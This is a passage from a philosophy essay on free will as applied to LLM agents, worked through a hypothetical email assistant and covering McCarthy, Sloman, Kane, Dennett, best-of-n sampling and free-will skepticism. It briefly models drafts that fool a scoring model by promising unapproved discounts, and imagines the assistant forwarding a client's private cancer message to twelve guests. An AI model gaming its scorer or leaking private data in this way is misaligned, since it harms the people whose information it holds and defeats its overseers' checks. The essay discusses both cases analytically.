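If c = 0 and g = 1 at the start, the assistant sends 0 at every step, so Thursday stays empty. If we disconnect the assistant's output and instead feed in 1, then 1, then only 0s, the number of meetings rises to 1, then 2, and stays there. So the assistant *can* bring about a Thursday with two meetings, although it never will. It can't bring about one with four, because no sequence of signals raises the number above 3. The calendar can't make the assistant give up its goal, because no signal the calendar could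 send affects g.

The original paper's example has three automata, all starting in state 0. The second jumps to state 2 at the first step and never returns to a lower state, so it is never in state 1. The first automaton can put it in state 1 by sending a 1 at the start instead of the 2 it actually sends. The third automaton can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from the first moves the second past state 1. What one automaton can do therefore depends on what the others actually do.

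McCarthy and Hayes thought that, for a program deciding what to do, "can" should mean roughly that some sequence of the program's outputs would achieve the result. The program hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it makes sense for it to treat every output as available. If it also receives signals from outside, "can" has two senses. In the first, one fixed sequence of outputs must achieve the result whatever signals arrive. In the second, the outputs may depend on the signals. An assistant can reply to whichever colleague writes first only in the second sense.

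### Where to disconnect the agent

Under this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system and not on how it works inside. This has the odd consequence that a brick put in the assistant's place and connected to the same wire "could" book two meetings.

McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this was counterintuitive, and dealt with it by disconnecting the person at different places. If we disconnect him at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we disconnect him where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. To get closest to the ordinary use of "can", they imagined an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, which holds all the person's knowledge. If we disconnect him there, he can't dial the President's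 secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

They didn't think any one of these notions of "can" was the correct one. If we keep narrowing "can", we end up with a notion on which people can do only what they actually do, which would be useless for making decisions.

The same problem arises for an LLM agent. If we disconnect it at its text output, it counts as able to log in to any account, because some string of characters is the password. That isn't what anyone means by its abilities. But there is no obvious place further inside to disconnect it, because the same weights hold the agent's knowledge and produce its decisions.

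What an automaton can do also depends on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who looks at a meeting and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They objected that each head interacts much more with its own body than with the other heads. Few systems can be divided into parts that exchange only a few signals, and a system that can be divided this way is very unlikely to have a second such division, so they considered the usual division into people and things objective. By this standard, it's probably more natural to treat the whole email assistant as the automaton than its language model alone, because the model and the loop exchange text at every step, while the assistant only occasionally sends a message to the outside world.

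### Working out the consequences before choosing

The brick example shows that having options in this sense isn't enough for free will. McCarthy (2000) added that an agent may know what it can achieve, and that free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little and a human has a lot. He also remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

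In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), McCarthy reduced the idea to two stages. The agent works out its possible actions and what each would lead to, then does the one whose consequences it prefers. If Result(a, s) is the situation that the agent expects after doing a in situation s, its choice between two actions is:

Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise

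McCarthy's example is greedy John, who expects $2 million from one action and $1 million from another. John always prefers more money, so he takes the first. The Result function covers both actions, so the rule for choosing is needed to determine which one happens. McCarthy thought the sensation of free will comes from a deterministic process using a theory with several open futures, together with the agent's ability to inspect the stage at which it has identified its options.

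By McCarthy's standard, a chess program has free will because it compares the consequences of its moves. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up each move in a table does not, even if it plays the same moves as a program that looks ahead. Because a simpler description explains the chess computer well enough, List denies that it has free will, whereas McCarthy's criterion depends on how the program works inside, regardless of how anyone explains it.

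McCarthy thought that experiments could still help, and he proposed one for apes. The ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and the prize bounces off six baffles to either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If practice on 32 of them lets the ape succeed on the other 32 without more trial and error, it is probably predicting the bounces. The same design would help show whether an LLM agent predicts consequences or has memorised which action goes with which situation, though an agent could also pass by finding a shortcut.

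According to McCarthy, a robot that represents its options can act sensibly where no existing rule covers the situation. It can also learn from its mistakes by working out what would have happened if it had acted differently. If it notices that it has too few options, it can set out to get more, as a person might drive to work instead of cycling to be able to shop on the way home. Sometimes it may want fewer options, as people do when they bind themselves with a promise.

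McCarthy deliberately left praise and blame out of his account of free will. In a 1984 letter headed *Free will and determinism*, he argued that philosophers ask whether someone "could have" acted otherwise because they care about blame, but a robot mostly needs to know what it can do next.

However, the theory alone doesn't capture the ordinary idea of acting freely. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has compared the consequences of his two options and picked the better one. An addict who takes a drug because he foresees a miserable evening without it has done the same, but neither acts freely in the ordinary sense. Conversely, an experienced driver who brakes automatically isn't comparing consequences, yet most people would hold him responsible if he failed to brake.

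### Sloman's list of design differences

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Sussex, thought it was a mistake to look for one criterion at all. His essay "How to dispose of the free will issue" appeared in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers. He argued that anyone who studies possible designs for intelligent agents in detail finds many differences between them, none of which matches the line that philosophers want to draw between free and unfree. For example:

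- Some agents can store and compare several motives at once, and others have only one at a time.
- Some get all their motives from a single top-level goal, and others have independent sources such as thirst and curiosity.
- Some can examine and change the processes that produce their motives. In others these change only as a side effect of something else, as in addiction.
- In some agents, subsystems can form goals that their superiors didn't give them.

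Each difference defines its own notion of freedom, which Sloman labelled free(1), free(2) and so on. He thought that if a robot is free in one of these ways but not another, the question of whether it is *really* free has no answer. He compared this to asking whether a virus is really alive.

Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) described a disagreement within AI that gives Sloman some support. Researchers in classical AI tended to think that an agent is less autonomous the more its environment determines what it does. Researchers who built robots that respond directly to their surroundings tended to think that an agent following a preset plan is a puppet. Boden thought the two intuitions could be reconciled, but they concern different features of a design.

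Incompatibilists can reply to Sloman that determinism isn't a design difference. Every agent on his list could exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists would say that none of them has free will there. Sloman's argument works better against people who agree that a machine could have free will and want to know exactly which machines do. Even they may need to draw a line for some purposes, such as deciding whether a person is fit to stand trial.

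### Free will or the belief in it

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum argued in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) that a deterministic robot in a deterministic world can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will". Their robot has the brain of a Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of a computer that makes some decisions consciously and others unconsciously. They say the robot can rightly claim to have free will while it consciously evaluates several options and hasn't committed to one.

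*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) gives two reasons why the machine it describes would have the *feeling* of free will. Before the machine has evaluated its possible moves in a chess game, it knows that it will make whichever one it judges best in the time available. Its model of the world also contains a symbol for itself, which it labels as choosing.

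But Blum and Blum also say that free will in the usual sense would require violating physics, so no animal or machine has it. If so, a robot that believes it has this kind of free will is wrong. Its belief is right only if it means something else, such as "I have several options and haven't yet settled on one". Blum and Blum do define the *exercise* of free will as choosing between options, which any machine with such a brain can do.

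So whether the position explains free will or only the belief in it depends on what the agent believes. If the email assistant believes that it can accept the meeting and that accepting would fill Thursday, both beliefs are true in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, and it couldn't choose sensibly without them. If it believes that nothing yet determines which reply it will send, that belief is false when the program is deterministic, and explaining why the assistant holds it is explaining an error.

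For this reason the position is unlikely to persuade an incompatibilist. The philosopher Fisher, whose objection is discussed in *Fisher's Argument* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi), argued against Sloman and Boden that nothing in AI can show that free will is possible in a deterministic universe, because free action requires a possibility that determinism rules out. McCarthy and Hayes's definition gives the agent possibilities only by treating it as disconnected from its own program, and in the actual world it stays connected. A compatibilist can reply that ordinary talk of what people can do works the same way. When we say that a guest can have tea or coffee, we mean that she will get whichever she asks for, and we ignore what in her brain determines her choice.

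The compatibilist's reply seems to be a good account of what it means to have options. It doesn't show that the guest or the assistant deserves praise or blame for its choice, and McCarthy never claimed that it did.

### What current LLM agents have and lack

An ordinary LLM agent, such as the email assistant, has some of these features and lacks others:

| Feature | Does an ordinary LLM agent have it? |
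|---|---|
| Different outputs that would bring about different results (McCarthy and Hayes) | Yes, through its tools |
| A representation of its own options (McCarthy) | Largely, since the prompt describes the tools |
| Comparison of consequences before acting (McCarthy) | Sometimes |
| Several motives at once (Sloman) | Yes, since a prompt can contain conflicting instructions |
| Independent sources of motives (Sloman) | Partly, since training gives the model tendencies that the user didn't ask for |
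| The ability to examine and change what produces its motives (Sloman) | Very limited, since it can edit its notes but usually not its weights |

The comparison of consequences is the hardest to judge. A chess program scores each move by estimating how good the position will be after it. A language model also scores its possible next tokens, but a high score for "accept" makes that word likely to come next. It doesn't measure whether a full Thursday would be better than an empty one.

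The agent comes much closer to McCarthy's two stages when it writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer or action. It may write that accepting would use up its user's writing time, that declining might offend an important client, and that asking for another day would avoid both problems, and then ask for another day. This counts only if the written comparison produces the choice. The model might also work out consequences inside the forward pass without writing them down, and a researcher would have to look inside the network to find out.

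The usual loop doesn't require the agent to compare consequences. Given the same invitation twice, it might compare three replies on the first run and immediately send a refusal on the second. In McCarthy's sense, it would have exercised free will on the first run, but not on the second unless the comparison happened inside the forward pass.

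## The libertarian view and systems that generate options and then select

McCarthy's agent compares several actions, but if its program is deterministic, it can take only one of them. Libertarians require that more than one future be possible at some point in the process leading to the choice, given everything that has happened up to then. A physical source of noise would meet this condition fairly easily. It is harder to say where in the machine the noise would have to enter and what else libertarians would ask for.

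Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), credits the philosopher David Wiggins with a good reply to critics who dismiss every undetermined choice as random. "Random" can mean that nothing determined the event or that the event was pointless. The critics have shown only that the choice is random in the first sense, so it may still have had a point.

Robert Kane, a leading contemporary libertarian, makes a related point with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. A man tries to shatter a glass tabletop by hitting it, and nothing determines whether it will break. If it breaks, he may well be responsible, because he did what he was trying to do.

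Libertarians also need the right kind of chance to exist in the right place, and the evidence about human brains does little to settle whether it does. With a machine, someone can look up where the random numbers come from.

### Agents that cause their own decisions

Ordinarily, when people say that a thing caused something, they could name an event as the cause instead. The sun causes sunburn, for example, because its radiation reaches the skin. Timothy O'Connor and other agent-causal libertarians think free decisions are different. They hold that the person, a thing that persists through time, causes the decision, and that this isn't shorthand for events in her brain causing it. They also hold that no earlier event determines that she will cause it.

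On O'Connor's view, a desire doesn't cause a decision, so he has to explain how reasons can explain what a person decides. He says that a desire explains the decision if the person already had the desire, believed that the act would satisfy it, and formed the intention to act in order to satisfy it. Critics object that a desire can't explain a decision without helping to cause it, just as dry brush helps to explain why lightning started a fire only because the dryness had some causal role. Randolph Clarke avoids the problem by holding that the agent and her reasons cause the decision together.

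To qualify, the email assistant itself would have to cause its refusals, beyond what the scores and the draw contribute. It isn't obvious what "the assistant itself" would be, since copies of the weights sit on many machines and the memory is a text file. Suppose it is the whole system, and physical noise determines the draw. If "accept" has a probability of 0.67, about 6,700 of 10,000 identical runs will accept. The scores and the noise already account for that figure, so either the assistant adds nothing or its free decisions happen to match the predicted frequency.

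An agent-causal libertarian could answer that the same puzzle arises for people if physics gives the probabilities of what neurons do. Some philosophers also hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by things, which would make agent causation less mysterious and easier for a machine to have. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an electron might then also be an undetermined cause of what it does. The difference between an electron and a free agent would have to lie in the agent's purposes, which compatibilists already ask about.

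### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane's theory relies on undetermined events inside the agent rather than on a special kind of cause. He thinks most free choices can follow from a person's character, so long as the person helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions.

Suppose a woman has promised to visit a sick friend, and her employer offers her double pay to work that evening. She believes she ought to visit, but she also wants the money. In Kane's account, she makes an effort to resist temptation, and the outcome is open because the strength of that effort is indeterminate, as a particle's position can be. Whichever option she chooses, she must choose it for a reason and without compulsion, and in choosing she must come to want to act on that reason more than on the other. She must also have been able to choose the other option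 under the same conditions.

The tabletop example helps only if she chooses the visit, because that is what she was trying to do. Kane therefore proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that she succeeds at something she was trying to do whichever she chooses. Critics doubt that it is rational to try to make two incompatible choices. They also point out that success makes the choice free only if the effort was free, and the same question then arises about earlier efforts, back to the first ones. Kane and Alfred Mele both suggest that responsibility is slight in small children and grows over a lifetime.

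An LLM agent can have something like the conflict Kane describes. The email assistant is instructed both to protect Thursdays and to look after important clients, so it would have a reason for either reply. But in Kane's account the indeterminacy is part of the conflict itself, whereas the assistant's draw works the same way whether it is choosing between "accept" and "decline" or between "Hi" and "Hello". One could reply that the assistant's conflict shows up in the probabilities. The draw matters a great deal if they are 0.5 and 0.5, and hardly matters if they are 0.98 and 0.02.

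The demand that the choice be self-forming is harder to meet. The draw usually leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent begins the next conflict with the same weights. An agent would come closer to meeting the demand if it recorded how and why it had settled the conflict, and then settled later conflicts accordingly.

### Chance first, then choice

In two-stage theories, chance affects only which options or considerations come to mind, and the agent's character and reasons then determine the choice among them. Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, argues that the American philosopher and psychologist William James was the first to propose such a theory, in 1884. Doyle, an astrophysicist and philosopher, has his own two-stage model and counts about a dozen such models in all.

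James's text only partly supports this two-stage reading. In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, he considers walking home from a lecture at Harvard by either Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He imagines that he takes Divinity Avenue, but the powers governing the universe then erase those ten minutes and return him to the door, and he takes Oxford Street with everything else the same. Both streets are available before he chooses, so the chance seems to be in the choice itself, and James writes that "indeterminate future volitions do mean chance". In a two-stage model, the same man with the same options would take the same street.

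Doyle has better evidence in James's other writings. In 1880 James compared new ideas to Darwin's chance variations, and in *The Principles of Psychology* he wrote that people first move at random or by reflex, and so learn movements they can later repeat on purpose. In these passages James explains where options come from but leaves open whether anything determines the choice among them.

The philosopher Karl Popper described the two stages more clearly. He had thought that amplifying quantum events could produce only random movements. In 1977 he said he had changed his mind, because a selection from random possibilities need not itself be random.

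Dennett, a compatibilist, worked out the most detailed version and offered it to libertarians. He first looked for places where chance would do no harm. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions on a box with buttons and pedals, and a radioactive source determines which she must use. Nobody can predict whether she will move a finger or a foot, but anyone can predict that she will answer "yes" when asked whether fish swim. Chance inside her would be just as harmless if it determined which of several hundred identical soup cans she picked up. Much of the sampling in a language model is similar, as when it determines whether the assistant writes "Sorry, I can't make Thursday" or "I'm afraid Thursday is full".

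Libertarians need chance to matter more than that, but Dennett thought it would be insane to want it at the end, where a coin flip could overrule a completed judgment. Ordinary sampling allows this, since the assistant may conclude that it should accept and still draw "decline".

Dennett placed chance before the final assessment. In his example, Jones must choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore College. Considerations A to F occur to her, and on that basis she chooses Swarthmore. Later G occurs to her, and she realises that it would have tipped the decision to Chicago. If nothing determined whether G would come to mind in time, nobody could have predicted her choice, even with full knowledge of her beliefs and preferences, though either choice would have made sense.

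Dennett thought this model had independent advantages. People decide under time pressure and can't review everything they know, so a partly random search may be an efficient design. Moral education can make some considerations more likely to come to mind without fixing the decision. The model also leaves room for the decision to stop thinking and act, which Dennett considered important to the sense of being responsible. Above all, he thought it explained why people feel that their choices originate with them. Someone who finds a proof in geometry can claim it as their own in a way that someone who finishes a long division can't, because finding a proof takes invention, which Dennett considered intelligent selection from randomly generated candidates.

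Mele's 1995 version takes more care to limit the loss of control. He lets chance affect which beliefs come to mind only where the person wouldn't control this even if determinism were true. She therefore loses little or none of what Mele calls proximal control, in which her own judgment fairly directly causes her behaviour. She also gains what he calls ultimate control, which an agent has if at no time before the decision are events or states wholly outside the agent enough to bring it about.

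### Drafts, branches and programs

Several common AI designs generate options and then select one. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n drafts from the same prompt, a scoring model gives each one a score, and the program sends the draft with the highest score. The scoring model is usually a second neural network trained on people's ratings of text. Chance affects the drafts, but the choice among them is then calculated from their scores, with no random step.

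Suppose the assistant must refuse a Thursday meeting without offending the client, and each draft is acceptable with probability p. A draft is then unacceptable with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n drafts are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of having at least one acceptable draft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draft independently has probability p = 0.2 of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.20 with one draft and 0.89 with ten. If p = 0.05, ten drafts give a chance of only 0.40, and it takes 59 to reach 0.95.

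The formula describes what is in the pool and not what the selector picks. Suppose a further 2% of drafts are unacceptable but fool the scoring model into giving them the top score, perhaps because they warmly promise the client a discount that nobody has approved. Suppose also that the scoring model ranks every acceptable draft above the remaining bad ones. The chance that a fooling draft turns up grows by the same formula, with 0.02 in place of p:

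| Drafts | Pool contains an acceptable draft | Pool contains a fooling draft | The program sends an acceptable draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 50 | more than 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

More drafts improve the result at first and then make it worse. As the number of drafts grows, the result depends less on luck and more on the scoring rule, including its mistakes.

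The selector also can't pick what the generator never produces. If p = 0, the formula gives 0 for any number of drafts. This matters when p varies between cases. If p is 0.4 for half of all invitations and 0 for the other half, which the model always misinterprets, the average is 0.2. Ten drafts then succeed only about half the time, compared with 89% if p were 0.2 for every invitation. Likewise, if G is something Jones has never learned, no amount of further thinking will bring it to mind.

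In Dennett's model, Jones weighs all her considerations together, whereas the scoring model in best-of-n compares finished replies and can't combine good points from different drafts. The assistant could easily follow Dennett's model more closely by sampling twenty considerations about the invitation, putting them all into one prompt, and then decoding its decision greedily. It would accept if "this client's contract is up for renewal" was among the twenty, and otherwise decline.

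Tree search applies selection earlier, while the model is still reasoning. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates them, and the program extends only the promising ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps and each proposed step is sound with probability 0.6. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.6^5, or about 0.08. Three full attempts use fifteen steps, and the chance that at least one is entirely sound is about 0.22. If the program instead uses the fifteen steps to generate three candidates at each stage, and the scorer always rates a sound step highest when there is one, the chance of success is (1 − 0.4^3)^5, or about 0.72. The selector influences which steps the model proposes next, much as a person's judgment of one idea leads to another.

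Program search also saves successful candidates and uses them to generate new ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which does this with its Gemini language models. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns scores. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code, the system runs and scores the results, and promising programs go into a database. Later prompts include some of these programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. The system is probably the closest existing match to the comparison that James and Popper drew with natural selection. Its discovery also fits Dennett's idea of authorship quite well, because nobody at Google DeepMind had written the procedure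 down beforehand.

### Whose scoring rule it is

Jones judges the considerations by her own preferences. In AlphaEvolve, the person with the problem writes the evaluation function, and the system can't decide that reducing the number of multiplications isn't worth pursuing. In best-of-n sampling, the scoring model reflects the ratings of people the assistant's user has probably never met.

The French poet Paul Valéry, whom Dennett quotes, said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose. If the language model and the scoring model are separate agents, the assistant only makes suggestions and something else decides. It seems more sensible to treat them as parts of one system, just as List attributes free will to a whole system and not to its hardware. Most of the system's character then lies in the scoring rule. With the same generator, a scorer that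 favours politeness would produce a quite different assistant from one that favours firmness.

That makes the rule part of the system, but the system still can't revise it. Jones can come to think that she cares too much about salary, and weigh it less next time. The assistant would have a comparable ability if it could notice that its scorer overrates flattery and correct for this in later choices. A typical best-of-n program has no such step. An engineer also fixes n in advance, so the system doesn't make the decision to stop that Dennett thought important. A program that kept drafting until a draft scored high enough would come closer. With p = 0.2 and a reliable scorer, it would need five drafts on average. These improvements don't depend on whether the drafts are determined.

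### What the chance adds

Dennett admitted that his own model would work equally well if the considerations that occurred to Jones depended on what she had eaten for breakfast. A programmer who wants random candidates needs only a sequence without a pattern, which a pseudorandom generator supplies. The source of the numbers doesn't matter for the drafts either, since every figure in the table stays the same as long as the numbers behave like independent draws.

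Mele's ultimate control depends on whether the noise is pseudorandom or physical. With a pseudorandom generator, the training run, the prompt and the seed together determine the reply, apart from stray hardware effects, and all of them come from outside the assistant. Physical noise would change this only if the noise source counts as part of the assistant. Otherwise, once the noise has arrived, outside events are again enough to determine the reply, even before the selector runs. Dennett thought that neuroscience would have no clear test for telling the two kinds of noise apart in a brain, but an engineer can check which kind a machine uses.

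Even if someone installs the noise source and the assistant has ultimate control in Mele's sense, incompatibilists still have an objection. It isn't up to the assistant which drafts turn up, or that the selector picks this one given those drafts, so it isn't up to the assistant which reply it sends. A two-stage theorist has to reject this inference, but it is close to the one that the Consequence Argument relies on. Someone who rejects it has lost a main reason for thinking that determinism threatens free will. Repeated rounds of selection don't seem to help, because the same reasoning applies to each round in turn. The objection applies to Jones as well.

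This may be why two-stage theories have attracted few libertarians. The Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* criticises them, especially Kane, for largely ignoring Dennett's proposal. Kane wants the agent to be able to go either way in the choice itself, and in Dennett's model Jones can't do that once A to F are all she has. Laura Ekstrom had defended another theory with chance only in the earlier stages, but in 2019 she criticised it and moved the chance into the choice. An engineer could do the same by having the program pick a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked, instead of always sending the best. The assistant could then go either way, and the luck objection would apply in full.

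The physicist Hans Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller put chance throughout the deliberation. Briegel (2012), in *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom*, describes an artificial agent that has a primitive kind of creativity and freedom while obeying physical law at every scale. The agent uses projective simulation, in which memory is a network of fragments of experience. When the agent meets a situation, it moves at random from fragment to fragment until it reaches an action. If the action brings a reward, the paths to that action become more likely. Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, argue that such a process can be an example of free agency in an indeterministic world. Elsewhere they argue that an agent of this kind can still behave very reliably.

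Brembs (2013) quotes Briegel's remark that people could in principle build free robots "even if human freedom were to be an illusion". Projective simulation seems to answer the objection that random events can play no sensible part in an agent's decisions. An LLM agent that samples a chain of thought is similar in that each sampled token changes the probabilities of what follows, so it might have as good a claim to freedom if it used physical noise. But both systems would run just as well on pseudorandom numbers. Physical noise is enough for a libertarian who requires only that the future not be settled in advance. Kane also requires the outcome to be the agent's own doing whichever way it goes, and replacing pseudorandom numbers with physical noise doesn't ensure that.

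## The view that neither humans nor machines have free will

Free will skeptics agree with libertarians that determinism would take away the control that free will requires, and with libertarians' critics that chance can't restore it. These reasons apply to machines as much as to people. On this view, a physical source of noise would do nothing to make the email assistant free.

Skeptics accept that people deliberate, make choices and sometimes improve themselves, but they deny that anyone has basic desert. To have basic desert is to deserve reward or punishment simply for what you did, whatever the effects. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, the American philosopher Gregg Caruso isolates this idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter or improve anyone. The judge's only possible reason to treat a murderer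 worse than a nurse would be what each of them deserves, and skeptics think the judge would have no such reason.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

The British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be truly responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. His Basic Argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You do what you do, in the situation you are in, because of the way you are.
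2. So you are truly responsible for your actions only if you are also truly responsible for how you are mentally, at least in part.
3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have intentionally made yourself that way.
4. To do that, you must already have had preferences and values that guided your choice.
5. You must then be truly responsible for those earlier preferences and values, which means that you chose them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
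6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose a man decides at thirty to become more generous, and succeeds. He decided to change because of values he already had, and he succeeded because he was already persistent. If he taught himself persistence at twenty, something about him at twenty explains why he did. Eventually the explanation reaches his genes and early upbringing, which he didn't choose. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that this makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

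If a random event in the man's brain made him generous, he would merely be lucky. Strawson makes the same objection to Kane, who thinks that people form themselves through efforts with undetermined outcomes. Other philosophers imagine a self that stands apart from a person's character, considers the motives that character produces and then decides. But such a self would also decide as it does because of the way it is, so the regress starts again.

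Strawson thinks his opponents have to reject step 2. Whether they can depends on what "truly responsible" means, which he explains through the story of heaven and hell. Someone is truly responsible for an action if it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment or bliss could be a just return for it. In this sense, he says, punishing people for what they do is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour.

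A compatibilist can say that a normal adult who acts without compulsion is responsible, however she came to be the way she is. Strawson grants in *The Bounds of Freedom* that this is an important sense of "responsible" and that people can be fully responsible in this sense. The dispute is then largely about which sense matters. Strawson says that the stronger sense has long been central to Western religion and morality. He also says that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years, but his own students are a poor sample.

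Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that some parts of common sense support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. This seems right. People soften towards a bully when they learn how his parents treated him, but they also admire a woman for a kind temperament she has had since birth. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Strawson says he is completely certain of his conclusion but admits that he can't really live with it from day to day.

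### Hard incompatibilism

Pereboom and Caruso reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They argue that none of the main theories of free will gives people the control that basic desert needs:

- Against compatibilism, they argue that a person whose actions follow from natural causes beyond her control is no more responsible than one whose actions a manipulator arranged. Pereboom defends this comparison in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*.
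- Against theories like Kane's, they raise the "disappearing agent" objection. Kane's woman could visit her sick friend or go to work, and everything about her up to that point is compatible with either. Nothing about her then seems to settle which one happens.
- Agent causation, in which the person herself causes the decision, could in theory provide the control. Caruso argues that it doesn't fit our best physical theories.

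Strawson argues that no possible being could be truly responsible. Pereboom and Caruso disagree, because they think a person or machine with the special causal power that O'Connor describes could be. But they see no good reason to think that any person or machine has this power.

An argument by elimination fails if any one of its parts fails, so a compatibilist can answer this one by finding a relevant difference between nature and a manipulator. In *Rejecting Retributivism* (2023), Caruso offers a more cautious argument, the Epistemic Argument, for those who remain undecided. Punishment does serious harm, so punishing offenders on the ground that they deserve it requires a very strong justification. Caruso thinks the unresolved objections to every account of basic desert leave this justification too weak. Even someone who thinks free will probably exists therefore has a reason not to punish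 people on the ground of desert.

The neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky gives the best-known popular version in his book *Determined* (2023). He traces behaviour back through brain activity seconds earlier, hormones, childhood, genes and culture, and finds no point at which a free choice could enter. Strawson's argument does not depend on this science, since it would apply equally to an agent with no brain.

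### Why "it's only a machine" makes no difference

An LLM agent acts as it does because of its weights, its prompt and the program around it, and it initially chose none of them. If someone lets the email assistant retrain itself, it might pick examples that make it more polite. But it would pick them because of the weights it already has, just as the man at thirty became generous because of the values he already had. Its developers and their training data shaped its first weights, as his parents and genes shaped his first values.

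According to free will skeptics, someone who says "it's only a machine, so it isn't free" is right about the machine but wrong to suggest that people are different. On this view, the blame can't pass to the developers, because they didn't create themselves either.

Even if neither humans nor machines have free will, they can differ in other ways that matter. People can suffer, and they usually understand a complaint. Whether an AI system can do either is a separate question, and skeptics about free will can take the answer into account when deciding how to treat the system.

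### Quarantine in place of punishment

Skeptics reject retributive punishment, which aims to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, so they need another reason for stopping dangerous people. Pereboom bases one on a comparison with disease. Most people think it is sometimes right to quarantine carriers of a dangerous disease, even those who aren't responsible for catching it, because others have a right to protect themselves. The same right could justify detaining a dangerous criminal, even if he doesn't deserve to suffer.

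Caruso, who has developed the idea further, bases it on the right to defend oneself and others rather than on producing the most good overall. A state may therefore use only the least restrictive measure that protects the public. Just as health authorities don't quarantine people for a common cold, a state shouldn't lock people up for minor offences, and monitoring may be the most it can justify. It should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as a hospital tries to cure its patients, and it may not make their lives more miserable than safety requires. Above all, it should prevent crime by dealing with causes such as poverty, abuse and addiction.

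Critics say that the rules of quarantine fit crime badly and that the model may neglect the dignity of victims. The model also seems to allow detaining someone who is dangerous but hasn't done anything yet. This is a serious problem when the detainee is a person, but a much smaller one for AI agents, because engineers routinely withhold access from untested software and few people think this wrongs the software. The problem would grow if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

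### How a skeptic would respond to a leaked message

Suppose the email assistant cancels a Thursday meeting and explains why by forwarding a client's private message about her cancer treatment to the twelve other guests.

Skeptics reject blaming the assistant in the sense of thinking that it deserves to suffer, as they would for a human secretary. But people also blame someone to communicate with him. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin 2024) discusses Miranda Fricker's view that the point of blame is to inspire remorse. Skeptics can keep a version of this without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer. Pereboom would replace resentment with moral sorrow or disappointment, which still show a person that he has done wrong. The secretary may then see why the client is hurt and become more careful with everyone's secrets.

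This kind of response loses its point if the assistant can't understand a moral demand. It will probably write a fluent apology, but that is weak evidence that it understood, because its training data contained many apologies. Its later behavior is a better test. If it understood the complaint, it should also keep quiet about another client's divorce, but still pass on a message when the sender has agreed. Even if it passed, free will skeptics would say only that complaining to it was useful, not that it deserved the complaint.

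Restriction doesn't depend on understanding. The owner could stop the assistant from forwarding messages, or require a person to approve each one. If this works, it is better than shutting the assistant down, under the principle of the least restrictive measure. The restriction should also cover every copy with the same weights and similar instructions, because they would probably make the same mistake.

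Instead of rehabilitating the assistant, the developers could retrain it on examples in which revealing private information gets a low score. Retraining doesn't require the assistant to understand a moral demand either, but it may teach the wrong lesson, such as avoiding the word "cancer". Gogoshin says that AI systems, unlike people, "can be readily reformed", which seems true only if someone checks how they behave in new cases. Caruso counts self-determination and respect as parts of well-being, so he limits how a state may reform a person. It is unclear whether the assistant has any well-being for such limits to protect.

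Repair means asking the guests to delete the message, telling the client what happened and compensating her. The assistant could send the emails, but the firm has the money and the relationship with the client. A sincere apology requires someone who understands what went wrong, so a person at the firm should make it.

The firm's employees don't deserve to suffer either, on this view, but they can take charge of the problem. The philosopher Bruce Waller calls this "take-charge responsibility" and compares it to a captain's responsibility for a ship. Waller argues, as Gogoshin recounts, that blame gets in the way of it. Toyota used to fire workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, and cars left the assembly line with multiple defects. Quality improved greatly after the company began welcoming reports of problems. Toyota also began treating workers as valued contributors, so the example can't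 show how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. Still, an engineer who noticed an earlier near-leak might keep quiet if he expected to lose his job.

### Replies from compatibilists

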